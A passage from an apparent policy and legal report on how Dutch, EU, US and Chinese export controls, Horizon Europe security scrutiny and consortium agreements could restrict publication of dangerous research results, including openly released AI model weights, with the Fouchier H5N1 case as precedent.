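The KNAW's report, which the government had requested, proposed a permanent Biosecurity Advisory Committee for Research in the Life Sciences. The health ministry would set it up at the Health Council, the government's scientific adviser on health. Researchers, their institutions and their funders could ask the committee about a research proposal or a finished result. Its members would combine knowledge of the science, laboratory security, and national and international threats, because the KNAW thought no existing body had all three kinds of knowledge.

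The committee would have advised, and the researchers would have kept the main responsibility. The KNAW wanted them to repeat the assessment during a project, since results and political circumstances change. It defined research as dual-use only if it met all three of these conditions: the work uses or could lead to knowledge that someone can misuse, there is an identifiable threat and a more than negligible chance of misuse, and the consequences for society could be serious.

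Dekker (2013), the state secretary for science, sent the report to parliament that December and said the government would work out its position during 2014. On 19 October 2015, the government accepted the KNAW's view of which research needed review and agreed that review should be possible early, but it saw no added value in a new body for the time being. It preferred to keep the advice close to the research. Institutions already employed biosafety officers, who could get support from the Biosecurity Office at the national public health institute. The foreign ministry, which knew about dual-use goods from its export control work, would give an early opinion on request.

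Erik van de Linde of the KNAW told Erasmus Magazine that the refusal was "a great pity". He said a single committee would have shown scientists where to go, and he could not imagine that foreign ministry staff were "fully up to date on virus mutations". Van der Bruggen added that dual use involves more than export control, and that both offices belong to the government and so are not independent.

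The government's answer on expertise is only partly convincing. Export officials know the lists and the security issues, and they can consult scientists, as they did in The Hague. But that meeting took place after the research was finished and had attracted worldwide attention. A researcher with an awkward result and no publicity would get whatever attention the ministry chose to give. A permanent committee would have had very little to do, though, if the absence of applications is a fair guide to how often such papers arise.

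### Which government can stop a joint paper

In April 2012 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the licence requirement also covered a third manuscript, which Fouchier had written with Kawaoka and with Derek Smith of the University of Cambridge. This part of the affair most resembles a consortium's situation, because the three authors worked in different countries and a Dutch licence governs only what people send from the Netherlands.

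If the Dutch government had refused a licence, Kawaoka could presumably have submitted the joint paper from Wisconsin under American rules, provided he already had the full text. Smith could have submitted it from Cambridge, where the same EU regulation applied because Britain was still a member, but British officials would have made the decision. Which state can stop a paper therefore depends on which partner submits it. Kawaoka's own H5N1 paper needed no Dutch licence.

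Partners can't freely avoid the Dutch licence requirement by submitting the paper from another country. Emailing a detailed draft to a co-author outside the EU is itself an export, so a Dutch team would need a licence to send it to an American partner for submission. The team could normally send the draft to a partner within the EU without a licence, although Dutch officials might have objected if this was obviously meant to avoid the requirement. The journal's location may also matter. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal, or perhaps any EU journal, would formally need no licence, even though it would be online around the world within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed this.

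The choice of partner matters more where national policies differ. Van 't Hoog (2016), in *Journalist's report on the symposium Improving Biosecurity*, found broad agreement that researchers should keep dangerous pathogens and technology from people who intend harm, but also found that Denmark and the Netherlands had different philosophies about how to regulate such research.

When several partners hold the complete result, release is more likely, because one government's refusal binds only the partner in its territory, and another partner can publish if its own government allows it. In the five-country language model example, every partner may hold a copy of the weights. If the university's government refused an export licence, the company could still post the model from another country, unless its own government or a contract prevented it. A consortium could prevent this in its own agreement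 by naming the partner that submits papers and forbidding the others to publish if that partner is refused a licence.

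## Export control rules and AI model weights

The Dutch government could demand an export licence for Fouchier's paper because the EU's control list named the virus he had altered. A government that wanted to hold back a trained model in the same way would normally rely on a list that names model weights, and the EU's list almost certainly does not. The United States added model weights to its list in January 2025 but abandoned the control four months later, and China proposed controls on some AI models in October 2026.

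### What the EU treats as an export

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) replaced the EU's 2009 export control regulation. Under it, exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to people outside the EU's customs territory, or making it available to them. Uploading a file to a public website therefore counts, wherever its servers are. The exporter is whoever decides to send the file or make it available. It applies for a licence in its own country, and the licence is valid throughout the EU.

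In a consortium, it may be unclear which partner must apply for an export licence. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), this depends on the contracts. The partner that has an agreement with the recipient abroad and the power to decide on the export must apply, whether it is an ordinary partner or the consortium's leader.

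An export needs a licence if the item is listed in Annex I, the EU's control list. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the additions include chips, chipmaking equipment, some information-security libraries and technology for gas turbine compressors. Neither this summary nor a similar one in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions AI models. The Commission's guidance matching research fields to the list includes only hardware, such as neural network chips, under artificial intelligence.

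A model could still match an entry written for other technology. For example, the list covers tools for generating or delivering intrusion software, or programs that break into computers. A general-purpose model that can write such code is probably not one of these tools, but a model trained specifically to write it might be.

The EU could also add model weights to its control list faster than before. It used to wait for international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists by consensus. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the EU now also adds items that the Arrangement could not adopt because a member blocked them.

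### The two exemptions

Annex I exempts software and technology in the public domain, meaning anything made available "without restrictions upon" its further dissemination. The European Commission applies this only to what is already public, not to what someone intends to publish, so a first release of listed open-source software without an export licence could break the law. Charging a fee or requiring registration is acceptable if anyone may pay or register, so a download page with an automatic form qualifies. Material is not in the public domain if the holder decides on each applicant individually, for example by having staff approve each download request.

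The exemption for basic scientific research covers technology but not software, and weights are hard to classify as either. The EU defines software as a collection of programs, which weights are not, but they are also unlike the written methods that counted as technology in Fouchier's case. If officials treated weights as software, their developers could not use the exemption even for basic research.

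For technology, the guidance suggests using Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised to measure how close an invention is to use. Results at levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, those at levels 3 and 4 are judged case by case, and those at higher levels do not qualify for the exemption. Industry funding also counts against the exemption. A paper on why a training method works might qualify, but a finished model that runs on ordinary software probably would not, especially if companies helped fund it. The guidance is clearer than the Dutch district court's reasoning about practical goals, but it defines the exemption about as narrowly.

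According to the guidance, a funder's open-access rule does not exempt anyone from these checks. But usually only a few passages of a paper contain controlled technology, and researchers can cut them, limit access to them, or apply for a licence. Enemark thought the old regulation lacked middle options like these.

### Items that are on no list

Catch-all controls can require an export licence for an unlisted item. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if an authority tells them that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Exporters who know of such a use must report it. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) records that some governments also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. Article 5 has similar rules for surveillance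 tools that may be used for repression.

Article 4 works best when an authority can investigate a buyer's plans. Weights posted publicly have no particular buyer. An authority might argue that weapons makers will be among the millions who can download them, but it is unclear whether such a general risk meets the test.

Article 9 suits a dangerous model better. A member state may prohibit exports of an unlisted item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, and need not identify a suspicious recipient. It must report the measure and its reasons to the Commission. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a compilation of lists from countries including Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The general notes of Annex I, including the public-domain exemption, also apply to these national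 lists.

In the example of the five-country language model, the university's government could thus restrict exports of the weights even though Annex I doesn't mention them. Under Article 10, the company's government could then enforce the same restriction by warning the company of a security concern, but it would not have to.

### The American rules and item 4E091

The US Export Administration Regulations, by contrast, do not apply to "published" technology or software, meaning anything that people can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a public website. The definition also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to co-authors, editors or conference organisers with the intention of making them public if accepted. Under a rule like this, Fouchier could have emailed his paper to *Science* without a licence, the requirement that caused him the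 most trouble.

The regulations also exclude the results of "fundamental research" that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. It can include software and work with a practical aim. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own confidential information, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the sponsor can forbid publication. A result comes under the regulations once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted. Even then, it may not need a licence, because most unlisted items need one only for embargoed countries, barred recipients or certain uses such as weapons.

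For a few months, the US export control list had an entry for model weights. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added item 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so the Bureau classed weights as technology. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to any destination. The rule did not cover open weights.

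Few public consortia would have come near the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. For OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, that comes to roughly 6 × (9 × 10^9 weights) × (10^13 tokens), or about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is almost 200 times below the threshold.

According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's note, the rule let exporters send controlled weights without a licence to organisations headquartered in allied and partner countries. The 18 eligible countries included Germany and the Netherlands but not Switzerland. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that a provision on foreign-made products covered 4E091, so the rule could also have reached models trained abroad. A European consortium using American chips might have had to comply even without an American partner.

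On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised to formally repeal and replace it. The announcement did not remove 4E091 from the regulations, so an American partner still has to check the current text. While the policy lasts, exporters do not need a licence solely because they are sending model weights abroad.

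### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their catalogue of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

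The draft addresses access to models more directly than the EU's rules do. It covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, while new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. European partners could therefore keep adapting Chinese models that are already free to download, but a Chinese partner would need permission to release a new model containing restricted technology. The list is not final, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a separate rule requiring advance registration took effect on the day of the proposal.

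### Does caution carry the heavier burden?

Public-domain exemptions seem to reward the less cautious choice. A consortium that gives its weights to everyone can claim the exemption, but one that checks applicants first loses it and may need export licences.

The American rule of January 2025 would have let a developer above the threshold post its weights for anyone in the world without a licence, but would normally have required a licence to share a closed model with a single Swiss laboratory.

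If Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation listed model weights, a consortium could not use the public-domain exemption for its first open release, since the weights would not yet be public. The usual licences would not cover an open release either, because an individual licence names one end-user and a global licence names particular users or countries. General authorisation EU001 lets exporters send most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States without an individual application. But the European Commission says that an author cannot use it to send a controlled article to an American journal, knowing that people everywhere will read it.

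EU001 would easily cover a gated release to a Canadian laboratory, but recipients in most other countries outside the EU would need a licence. The burden of gating would therefore start small and last as long as the consortium accepted applicants, while the whole burden of an open release would come before the release. Once weights were public, other people could pass them on freely even if the original release had been illegal, because the guidance does not hold later users responsible for the first violation.

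The EU's definition of "in the public domain" concerns limits on passing material on, so a model that anyone may copy is probably still in the public domain even if its licence bans using it for surveillance. A licence that forbids redistribution would probably take the model out of the public domain.

As long as no EU list names model weights, neither open nor gated release normally needs a licence. A consortium that screens applicants may learn about intended uses that an open publisher would not. If an applicant writes that the model is for a missile programme, the consortium would have to notify the authority before sending the weights, though it could also refuse the request. This duty is a minor burden, and a poor reason to choose open release for a model that the partners think is dangerous.

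### Four partners and one model

Suppose a German university trains a model and shares the weights with a Dutch institute, a Swiss institute and an American university. The model has civilian uses, no partner knows of a suspicious recipient, and no government has invoked a catch-all clause. When the project ends, the partners choose between posting the weights publicly and approving applicants one at a time.

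| Step | Whose law applies | Licence needed now? | If Annex I listed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| German partner sends weights to the Dutch partner | German and EU | No | Normally no |
| German partner sends weights to the Swiss or American partner | German and EU | No | Yes, but EU001 may cover it |
| Swiss partner returns an altered version | Swiss | No, unless the Swiss list covers it | Depends on the Swiss list |
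| American partner returns an altered version | American | No, while 4E091 is not enforced | No change |
| German partner posts the weights openly | German and EU | No | Yes, and EU001 does not fit |
| American partner posts the weights openly | American | No, because they are then published | No change |
| German partner approves applicants one at a time | German and EU | No | None within the EU, EU001 for the nine countries, a specific licence elsewhere |

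Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own export control law, but Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, advises Swiss exporters to study changes to the EU's rules too.

A plan to publish the weights at the end of the project would affect sharing during it. If Annex I listed weights and the partners had agreed that the American university would post them online, the German university would know that the weights would leave the United States. By the Commission's reasoning about journal articles, it then could not use EU001 even to send them to the American university.

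Sending listed weights through the Netherlands would not reliably get round this. Transfers within the EU generally need no licence, except for a short list of especially sensitive items in Annex IV. But under Article 11 a government may require a licence for other listed items when the sender knows that the final destination is outside the EU and nobody will work on the item before it leaves. The transfer could meet those conditions if the Dutch partner reposted the file unchanged, but might not if the partner first did substantial further training in the Netherlands.

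EU countries also have to consult each other on some export licences. The German authority would have to consult the Dutch one if the German university applied for an individual licence to export the listed weights to a country outside the EU001 group and the weights were also on a Dutch server. If the Dutch authority objected within ten working days, its objection would bind the German authority. The Swiss and American governments have no such veto.

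## The Horizon Europe security appraisal

Export control applies once someone wants to send a result abroad, whereas the EU runs its security check on the research it funds before the work begins. Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, has about €86 billion for research and innovation outside defence. A consortium normally needs at least three independent organisations from three countries, at least one of them in the EU.

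The legal basis for the check is Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695*, which set up Horizon Europe. Projects must follow EU and national security rules, especially those that protect classified information. Where appropriate, applicants must assess the security problems in their own proposals, and the European Commission or another funding body must examine proposals that raise any. The funder may at any time reject or end a project that breaks these rules. Bodies that spend the programme's money on the Commission's behalf can sometimes depart from the programme's other rules, but not from this article.

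### Who looks at a proposal, and when

Every applicant fills in a table of security questions. *Security Appraisal Procedure* (Chondrogianni, 2021), a presentation by the Commission's home affairs department (DG HOME), lists the three main ones: whether the work involves classified information, whether someone could misuse the results, and whether national security restrictions or other security issues apply.

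The Commission can flag a research topic as security-sensitive in advance. Applicants then write a longer security section, and any proposal good enough for funding goes straight to national experts. Misiak (2026), in *Security Appraisal*, told applicants that most topics in the programme's civil security cluster are flagged. Martínez-Garcia, in *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, adds some space topics and digital ones such as quantum technology.

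The civil security cluster has an indicative budget of about €1.3 billion, less than 2% of the programme. The cluster for digital technology, industry and space has about €13.5 billion, and a consortium seeking money to train a language model would more naturally apply there. Most proposals for AI models therefore probably arrive without a flag and reach the experts only if someone notices a problem.

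Staff at the body that awards the grant pre-screen proposals during the scientific evaluation or soon after it. They look at every unflagged proposal whose applicant answered yes to a security question, and they can also pick out a proposal whose applicant answered no. DG HOME then screens all of these and decides which ones the experts should see. In 2021 Chondrogianni described the test as whether a proposal was "very likely" to raise security issues that need safeguards, while in 2026 Misiak described it as "likely". The difference may only be looser wording, but officials who apply "likely" literally will send more proposals on.

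The last step is security scrutiny. A group of 58 experts from EU member states, about two per country, does this work, according to Horizonte Europa (2023), Spain's advisory service for applicants. Most work for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. During scrutiny, the national authorities decide which parts of a project need more protection, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* from HaDEA, the EU agency that runs the programme's health and digital projects.

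The experts read the proposal, including the applicants' answers about security. They consider whether the project will use or produce sensitive information and whether the applicants have dealt with it properly, but they do not reassess the science. They finish before anyone signs the grant agreement, so they can judge only the plan. The Commission or the funding body may carry out security checks during the project or after it ends.

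### What the experts can require

If the experts find no security concern, the grant agreement has no security section and the project goes ahead like any other. They can also refuse a project if the information is too sensitive for the programme, or if the applicants lack the experience, skills or authorisations to handle it. A refused project gets no funding, regardless of its scientific merit.

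In intermediate cases, the experts write a report with requirements that become part of the contract. The experts may limit who can read certain deliverables (the outputs a consortium has promised to hand over) or require that they be classified. They may also require staff training or a change to part of the work plan.

Some projects have to appoint a project security officer, who makes sure that people handle classified information correctly, or a security advisory board, which reviews deliverables throughout the project and proposes adding or removing restrictions. Under the template in the European Commission's *Information on Security Issues* (2022), the board has an odd number of members (at least three), drawn from outside reviewers and likely users who know the field. The template requires a board only for projects with classified information, so an open AI project would normally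 have none. However, the experts' list of possible requirements seems to let them ask for one.

Each deliverable carries a label that determines who may read it.

| Label | What it is for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public (PU) | Results for unrestricted release | Anyone |
| Sensitive (SEN) | Trade secrets, results awaiting a patent and other confidential material | Whoever the grant agreement allows |
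| Sensitive for security reasons | Material that could help an attacker, such as gaps in critical infrastructure | The consortium, the funder and approved outsiders who need it |
| EU RESTRICTED | Disclosure could be disadvantageous to the EU or a member state | Organisations named in the project's classification guide |
| EU CONFIDENTIAL | Disclosure could harm essential interests | Named organisations with security clearance for the organisation and its staff |
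| EU SECRET | Disclosure could seriously harm essential interests | The same as for EU CONFIDENTIAL |
| EU TOP SECRET | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave harm | Nobody, because Horizon Europe cannot fund such work |

A partner outside the EU can read classified material only if its country has an agreement with the EU on protecting such material. The 2022 template lists agreements with 13 countries, including Switzerland and the United States. Other partners may stay in the project without seeing the classified parts. The template also provides for a "blind contributor", an organisation that supplies material for a document it may not read.

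The security version of SEN resembles the sharing system that officials could not set up for the flu papers in 2012. It names the people who may have the material and makes somebody responsible for the list. But the Commission designed it for documents with a few known readers. The consortium has to identify outside readers in advance, show why they need access and get written approval for every change. That could work for a model that three national cybersecurity agencies want to study, but it would be unworkable for one that 500 laboratories want to download.

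### Misuse, ethics and the civil-only rule

Official descriptions of what scrutiny covers differ somewhat. According to *Security Appraisal Procedure*, slides that the Commission showed to national advisers in November 2025, scrutiny protects EU classified information, with "no ethics assessment, no dual-use, no restrictions". About three months later, Misiak said its purpose was to deal with results that could contribute to crime or terrorism. A language model that helps people break into computers would seem to fall outside the scope described in the slides but well within the scope Misiak described.

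The most likely explanation is that officials use "dual-use" as EU export law does, for things with both civilian and military uses. Help for criminals and terrorists falls under a separate heading, misuse. The 2025 slides fit this reading, because they also include misuse in the appraisal's objectives, and the applicant's table still has questions about it. "No restrictions" probably refers to limits on which countries may take part. The European Commission's *Research Security* lists such limits separately from the security appraisal, along with the Commission's right to object to some transfers of results.

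Only some kinds of misuse go to the security experts. Under the European Commission's guidance note *Potential misuse of research* (2021), applicants enter two kinds of research in the security table: work that criminals or terrorists could adapt, and work that could lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other kinds of misuse go in a separate ethics table. The note's examples of misuse include surveillance technology that curtails civil liberties, and profiling that people could use to stigmatise or harass minorities. A model that is good at hacking belongs in the security table, but one that is good at manipulating voters could end up in either.

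The ethics procedure has its own experts and runs alongside security scrutiny. Applicants must describe all foreseeable ethics issues, including the likely effects of the work, and officials screen every proposal for serious ones. AI projects must also follow "ethics by design", building ethical requirements into a system from the start. The funder must reject or end a project once it has established that the work is ethically unacceptable, whereas Article 20 allows but does not require it to do so for a security breach.

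Military use comes under a different rule, Article 7 of the regulation, which requires research in the main programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Defence research has its own fund of about €9.5 billion. On a natural reading, the civil-only rule concerns the researchers' aims, so a consortium that trains a general language model for Europe's languages complies even if an army could use the result.

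The civil-only rule therefore determines what the EU funds and has little bearing on what a consortium may publish. If a civil project happens to produce a model of military value, the security scrutiny apparently does not cover that value, and the rule does not forbid releasing the model. Export control is the remaining possible restriction, but the EU's control list almost certainly does not cover model weights.

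### A language model in its third year

Suppose the five-country consortium applies to Horizon Europe under an unflagged topic. It promises to release the weights openly at the end of the third year, and it answers no to the question about misuse. The answer is honest because the partners plan to build a model no stronger than those anyone can already download. In month 34, the university finds in testing that the model can guide a beginner through breaking into widely used software.

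| Step | When it happens | Could it stop the open release? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's security table | With the application | Only if the partners foresee the ability |
| Pre-screening and screening | Around the scientific evaluation | Only if officials doubt the partners' answer |
| Scrutiny | Before signature | Yes, by restricting the weights in advance or setting a condition |
| Review by an advisory board | Throughout the project | It could propose a restriction, but this project probably has no board |
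| Change to the grant agreement | Any time during the project | Yes, if someone asks and the funder agrees |
| Security check | During or after the project | Perhaps, but the release may not break any rule |

The most powerful steps come before there is a model to test. The guidance on misuse asks applicants to consider risks that will outlast the project, but the field moves so fast that an applicant's guess about a model three years away is of little use. Cautious applicants could answer yes on misuse whenever they plan to train a large model. Officials would then at least have to consider the question, though if everyone did this, they would soon learn nothing from the answer.

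The experts could avoid the problem by setting a condition. Their report may include security recommendations beyond the usual ones, and they could probably use these to require a test for hacking ability before any release, with an outside board to read the results. NIH did something similar when it told virologists to stop and report back if a modified virus grew too well. A condition would place little burden on the consortium, and the experts would not need to predict the result. However, no rule obliges them to set one, and in this case they would never see the proposal unless an official doubted the partners' answer.

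In month 34, the university's best move under the security rules is to request a change to the grant agreement that would make the weights sensitive for security reasons instead of public. DG HOME assesses such requests together with the project's officer at the funding body and the advisory board, if the project has one. But somebody has to make the request, and the company and the coordinator both have reasons not to. The university could presumably alert the project officer itself, but that would set it against its partners. Until the change goes through, the weights are still a public deliverable, so anyone who posts them is following the grant agreement, and the funder would struggle to call that a breach of security. The partners' contractual right to object to one another's publications may be a quicker way to stop the release.

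The labels create a further difficulty because the consortium attaches them to deliverables one by one. Martínez-Garcia lists digital security as a sensitive subject and vulnerability assessments as a sensitive type of result. An official who reads the university's report on the hacking test might well restrict it but not the weights, which are more dangerous.

According to the 2025 *Security Appraisal Procedure*, officials can revise a project's labels after the project has ended. This protects a report in a restricted archive but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

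### What applicants and officials complain about

Applicants complain mainly about the time the process takes. Martínez-Garcia, who advises Spanish applicants, warns that a security flag can delay the signing of a grant, and HaDEA confirms that it may be unable to sign until a project meets certain conditions. Three extra months matter a great deal to a project that has booked time on a supercomputer. The Commission usually replies that scrutiny is a legal obligation, applies only to proposals in line for funding, and is not a second evaluation. This addresses the fear that security experts will overturn a good scientific score, but not the complaint about delay.

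Classification also makes it harder to work with partners outside the EU. These partners lose access only to the classified deliverables, but AI projects usually centre on the model, and a partner without access to the weights has little left to do.

Officials, for their part, complain that applicants confuse commercial secrecy with security. In its 2022 template, the Commission tells applicants to keep patents and trade secrets out of the security table, and the 2025 slides include a reminder to consider sensitivity for security reasons when choosing a label. Misiak advises applicants with sensitive results to share them with fewer people, describe them in less detail or use a made-up scenario. These methods suit a report on an airport's weak points, but model weights have no less detailed version, and anyone who has them can cheaply undo the model's safeguards.

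The experts may also not know enough. The Dutch academy's representative doubted that foreign ministry staff could keep up with virus mutations, and interior ministry staff may likewise struggle to keep up with language models. But the experts only have to decide whether a plan needs safeguards, and nobody else could reliably predict years ahead what an untrained model will be able to do. That uncertainty is another reason to test the finished model. An advisory board with the right members could judge the results far better than the 58 experts, who have never seen them.

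### Dual-use research after 2027

The European Union began to relax the civil-only rule in December 2025, when *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made a "targeted exception" for the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that supports new companies. The EIC could use the exception from June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Start-ups and smaller companies can get grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, and AI is among the eligible fields, as The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reports. The money goes mostly to individual companies, so the exception does not change the rule for ordinary research consortia.

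The next programme, for 2028 to 2034, could go much further. The Commission proposed it in July 2025 with a budget of €175 billion. A day later, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, confirmed that it would support dual-use projects throughout, according to Science|Business. The Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the EIC. Lakos, an MEP, welcomed the change and said it was time "for Europe to broaden its perspective" after 40 years of purely civilian research. René Repasi, a Socialist MEP, was wary. That October, other MEPs also raised concerns about mixing civil and military research, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal*.

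Supporters of combining civil and defence research point to the threat to Europe. The Council of the EU's *EU Research and Innovation for Dual Use, Security and Defence* (2025), a discussion paper for ministers, argues that Europe must be able to act and should look for ways to combine the two, as other powers do. A forthcoming study described in the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) also favours prioritising technologies with both civil and defence uses. Universities have been more cautious. In Udice's *The latest developments in European negotiations* (2026), French research universities asked for a clear line between dual-use and military research, and for an explanation of what the change would mean for partners from certain non-EU countries.

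The universities have reason to ask about partners, because the December 2025 regulation allows the EIC to limit its dual-use funding to companies from EU member states and selected associated countries, and to exclude companies under foreign control. If the next programme applied similar limits to research consortia, some current partners could not join dual-use projects. The remaining partners might also find it harder to promise open weights, since a government that pays for a model partly for its military value has reason to keep it from rivals.

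None of this is law yet. The partial position that the member states prepared in June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would have the EIC support defence and dual-use start-ups but leaves the budget open. The Parliament had expected to vote in September or October (*ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal*, 2026), but its research committee adopted its position only on 10 November, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the full Parliament still has to approve it, and that talks cannot start until the member states agree their own mandate, including the overall budget. Until a new regulation replaces the present one, research consortia applying to Horizon Europe remain under the civil-only rule and Article 20.

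## What partners and funders can block by contract

If security experts placed no restrictions on a project at the start, its partners have to rely on their contracts when a dangerous result turns up later. Horizon Europe partners sign a grant agreement, whose standard text is the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), and a consortium agreement. The consortium agreement is compulsory for projects with several partners, but the Commission endorses no particular version, according to University College Dublin's guide *Consortium Agreements for EU Horizon Europe award (DESCA model)*.

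### The duty to publish

Under the grant agreement, partners must publish their results "as soon as feasible", subject to restrictions for intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests. The contract's definition of research outputs includes models, so model weights almost certainly count as results. Partners must also give open access to their research data unless this would harm their legitimate interests or conflict with other constraints, and must justify any exception in the project's data management plan.

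None of these exceptions mentions danger to the public. "Security rules" comes closest, but the phrase most naturally means rules that already apply to a result, such as a restricted dissemination level. If nobody foresaw the danger, no such rule will be in place.

A partner can withhold its own dangerous finding without much risk despite its duty to publish, because that duty has no fixed date and the funder can cut a grant only for substantial errors, irregularities, fraud or a serious breach. Stopping another partner from publishing is much harder.

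### Notice and objection

A partner that intends to publish must give the others at least 15 days' notice, with sufficient information about the results. Any other partner may object within 15 days of receiving the notice if it can show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests in relation to the results or the background, meaning the knowledge and data that partners brought into the project. The results must then stay unpublished unless appropriate steps are taken to safeguard those interests.

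These are calendar days, and partners can agree on different periods. The rule has no end date and does not specify who decides whether an objector has shown enough. *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022), an extract from the contract, has the same text, so the wording is at least four years old.

Many consortia base their contracts on DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024). It extends the notice a partner must give before publishing to 45 days and the time others have to object to 30. These were the default periods in *Article 29* of the grant agreement for Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe. DESCA's procedure applies during the project and for one year afterwards. After that, a partner under an unaltered DESCA contract could publish its results without notice.

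DESCA accepts an objection on any of three grounds:

- Publication would adversely affect the protection of the objector's results or background.
- It would significantly harm the objector's legitimate interests in relation to its results or background.
- It would include the objector's confidential information.

The objector must ask for precise changes and must not unreasonably keep objecting once the others have taken appropriate measures. It can request a delay of at most 90 days, after which the other partner may publish, "provided that the objections of the objecting Party have been addressed". It is unclear what happens after 90 days if the objections have not been addressed. The objector could point out that the grant agreement has no 90-day limit and prevails if the two contracts conflict.

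Under another, much stronger DESCA rule, no partner may publish another's unpublished results without the owner's written approval, and the owner doesn't have to give a reason. Results belong to the partner that generates them, or to several partners jointly if nobody can separate their contributions. In the five-country example, the university could therefore keep the company from publishing its report on the hacking test. If the university had trained the model alone, it could withhold the weights too.

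Partners who trained a model together are less able to block each other from publishing it, because each can argue that it is publishing its own result. The university's best reply would be that the company cannot grant an open licence alone. By default, a joint owner may license a joint result to outsiders only with 45 days' notice, fair compensation to the other owners and no right to sub-license, whereas open licences usually let recipients pass a model on. If the consortium chose DESCA's alternative clause, which removes the notice and compensation requirements, the university would lose most of this argument.

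### Objecting on the public's behalf

Neither contract allows a partner to object simply because a result endangers the public. Under both, an objection must rest on harm to the objector itself. The second of the three grounds is the most flexible, but it too concerns the objector's interests in its own results or background.

The university would have to present the danger as a harm to itself. For example, it could argue that attacks using the model would damage its reputation and perhaps expose it to lawsuits. The company would answer that under DESCA each partner alone is liable for harm that its own use of the results causes to outsiders. That clause divides liability among the partners, but it doesn't stop a victim from suing the university.

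The university could also cite the ethics rules in the grant agreement, which require research to meet "the highest ethical standards" and make researchers accountable for its wider impacts. A partner has an interest in staying out of a project that breaks these rules, but the funder reduces each partner's grant separately, so the university might not lose funding for the company's breach.

The reputation argument is probably the better one, because it concerns the university's own work. The university might use it to delay a paper and have parts of it cut. It is less likely to keep model weights private permanently, since the company could offer to remove the university's name and say that this addresses the objection.

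Confidentiality is more useful for the test report than for the weights. Partners must keep material confidential for five years after the final payment if the sender marked it as confidential when sharing it. The university should therefore mark its report before sharing it. Marking the weights would achieve little if the grant agreement promises their release, because DESCA exempts disclosures that the grant agreement provides for.

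### What a consortium could write in

A consortium could add a fourth ground for objection, that publication would create a serious risk to public safety. Other contracts already protect more than the partners' interests. Law Insider's *Common use of Dissemination Clause in Contracts* includes a clause from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to the ITER fusion reactor. The clause requires publications to be compatible with the defence interests of EU member states, and gives the funder 45 days' notice and 30 days to object.

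Companies might fear that a rival would object to publication on safety grounds to delay their products. Outside experts, rather than the partners, could rule on these objections by a fixed deadline. DESCA already provides for an external advisory board whose members are bound by a confidentiality agreement. It also suggests different notice periods for different kinds of publication, so the period could be longer for model weights than for papers.

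A simpler change would be to have the General Assembly, in which each partner has one vote, decide whether to release weights. DESCA's list of the assembly's decisions does not include publication. If it did, any partner could veto a release that would severely affect its "legitimate interests", even if those interests were unrelated to its results. This wording would better cover the university's worry about its reputation.

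The partners should settle these points before they sign, because later changes require every partner's signature. They also need to put the condition in the project description attached to the grant agreement. If that description promises open weights in month 36 without conditions, it may override a safety clause in the consortium agreement.

### What the funder can stop

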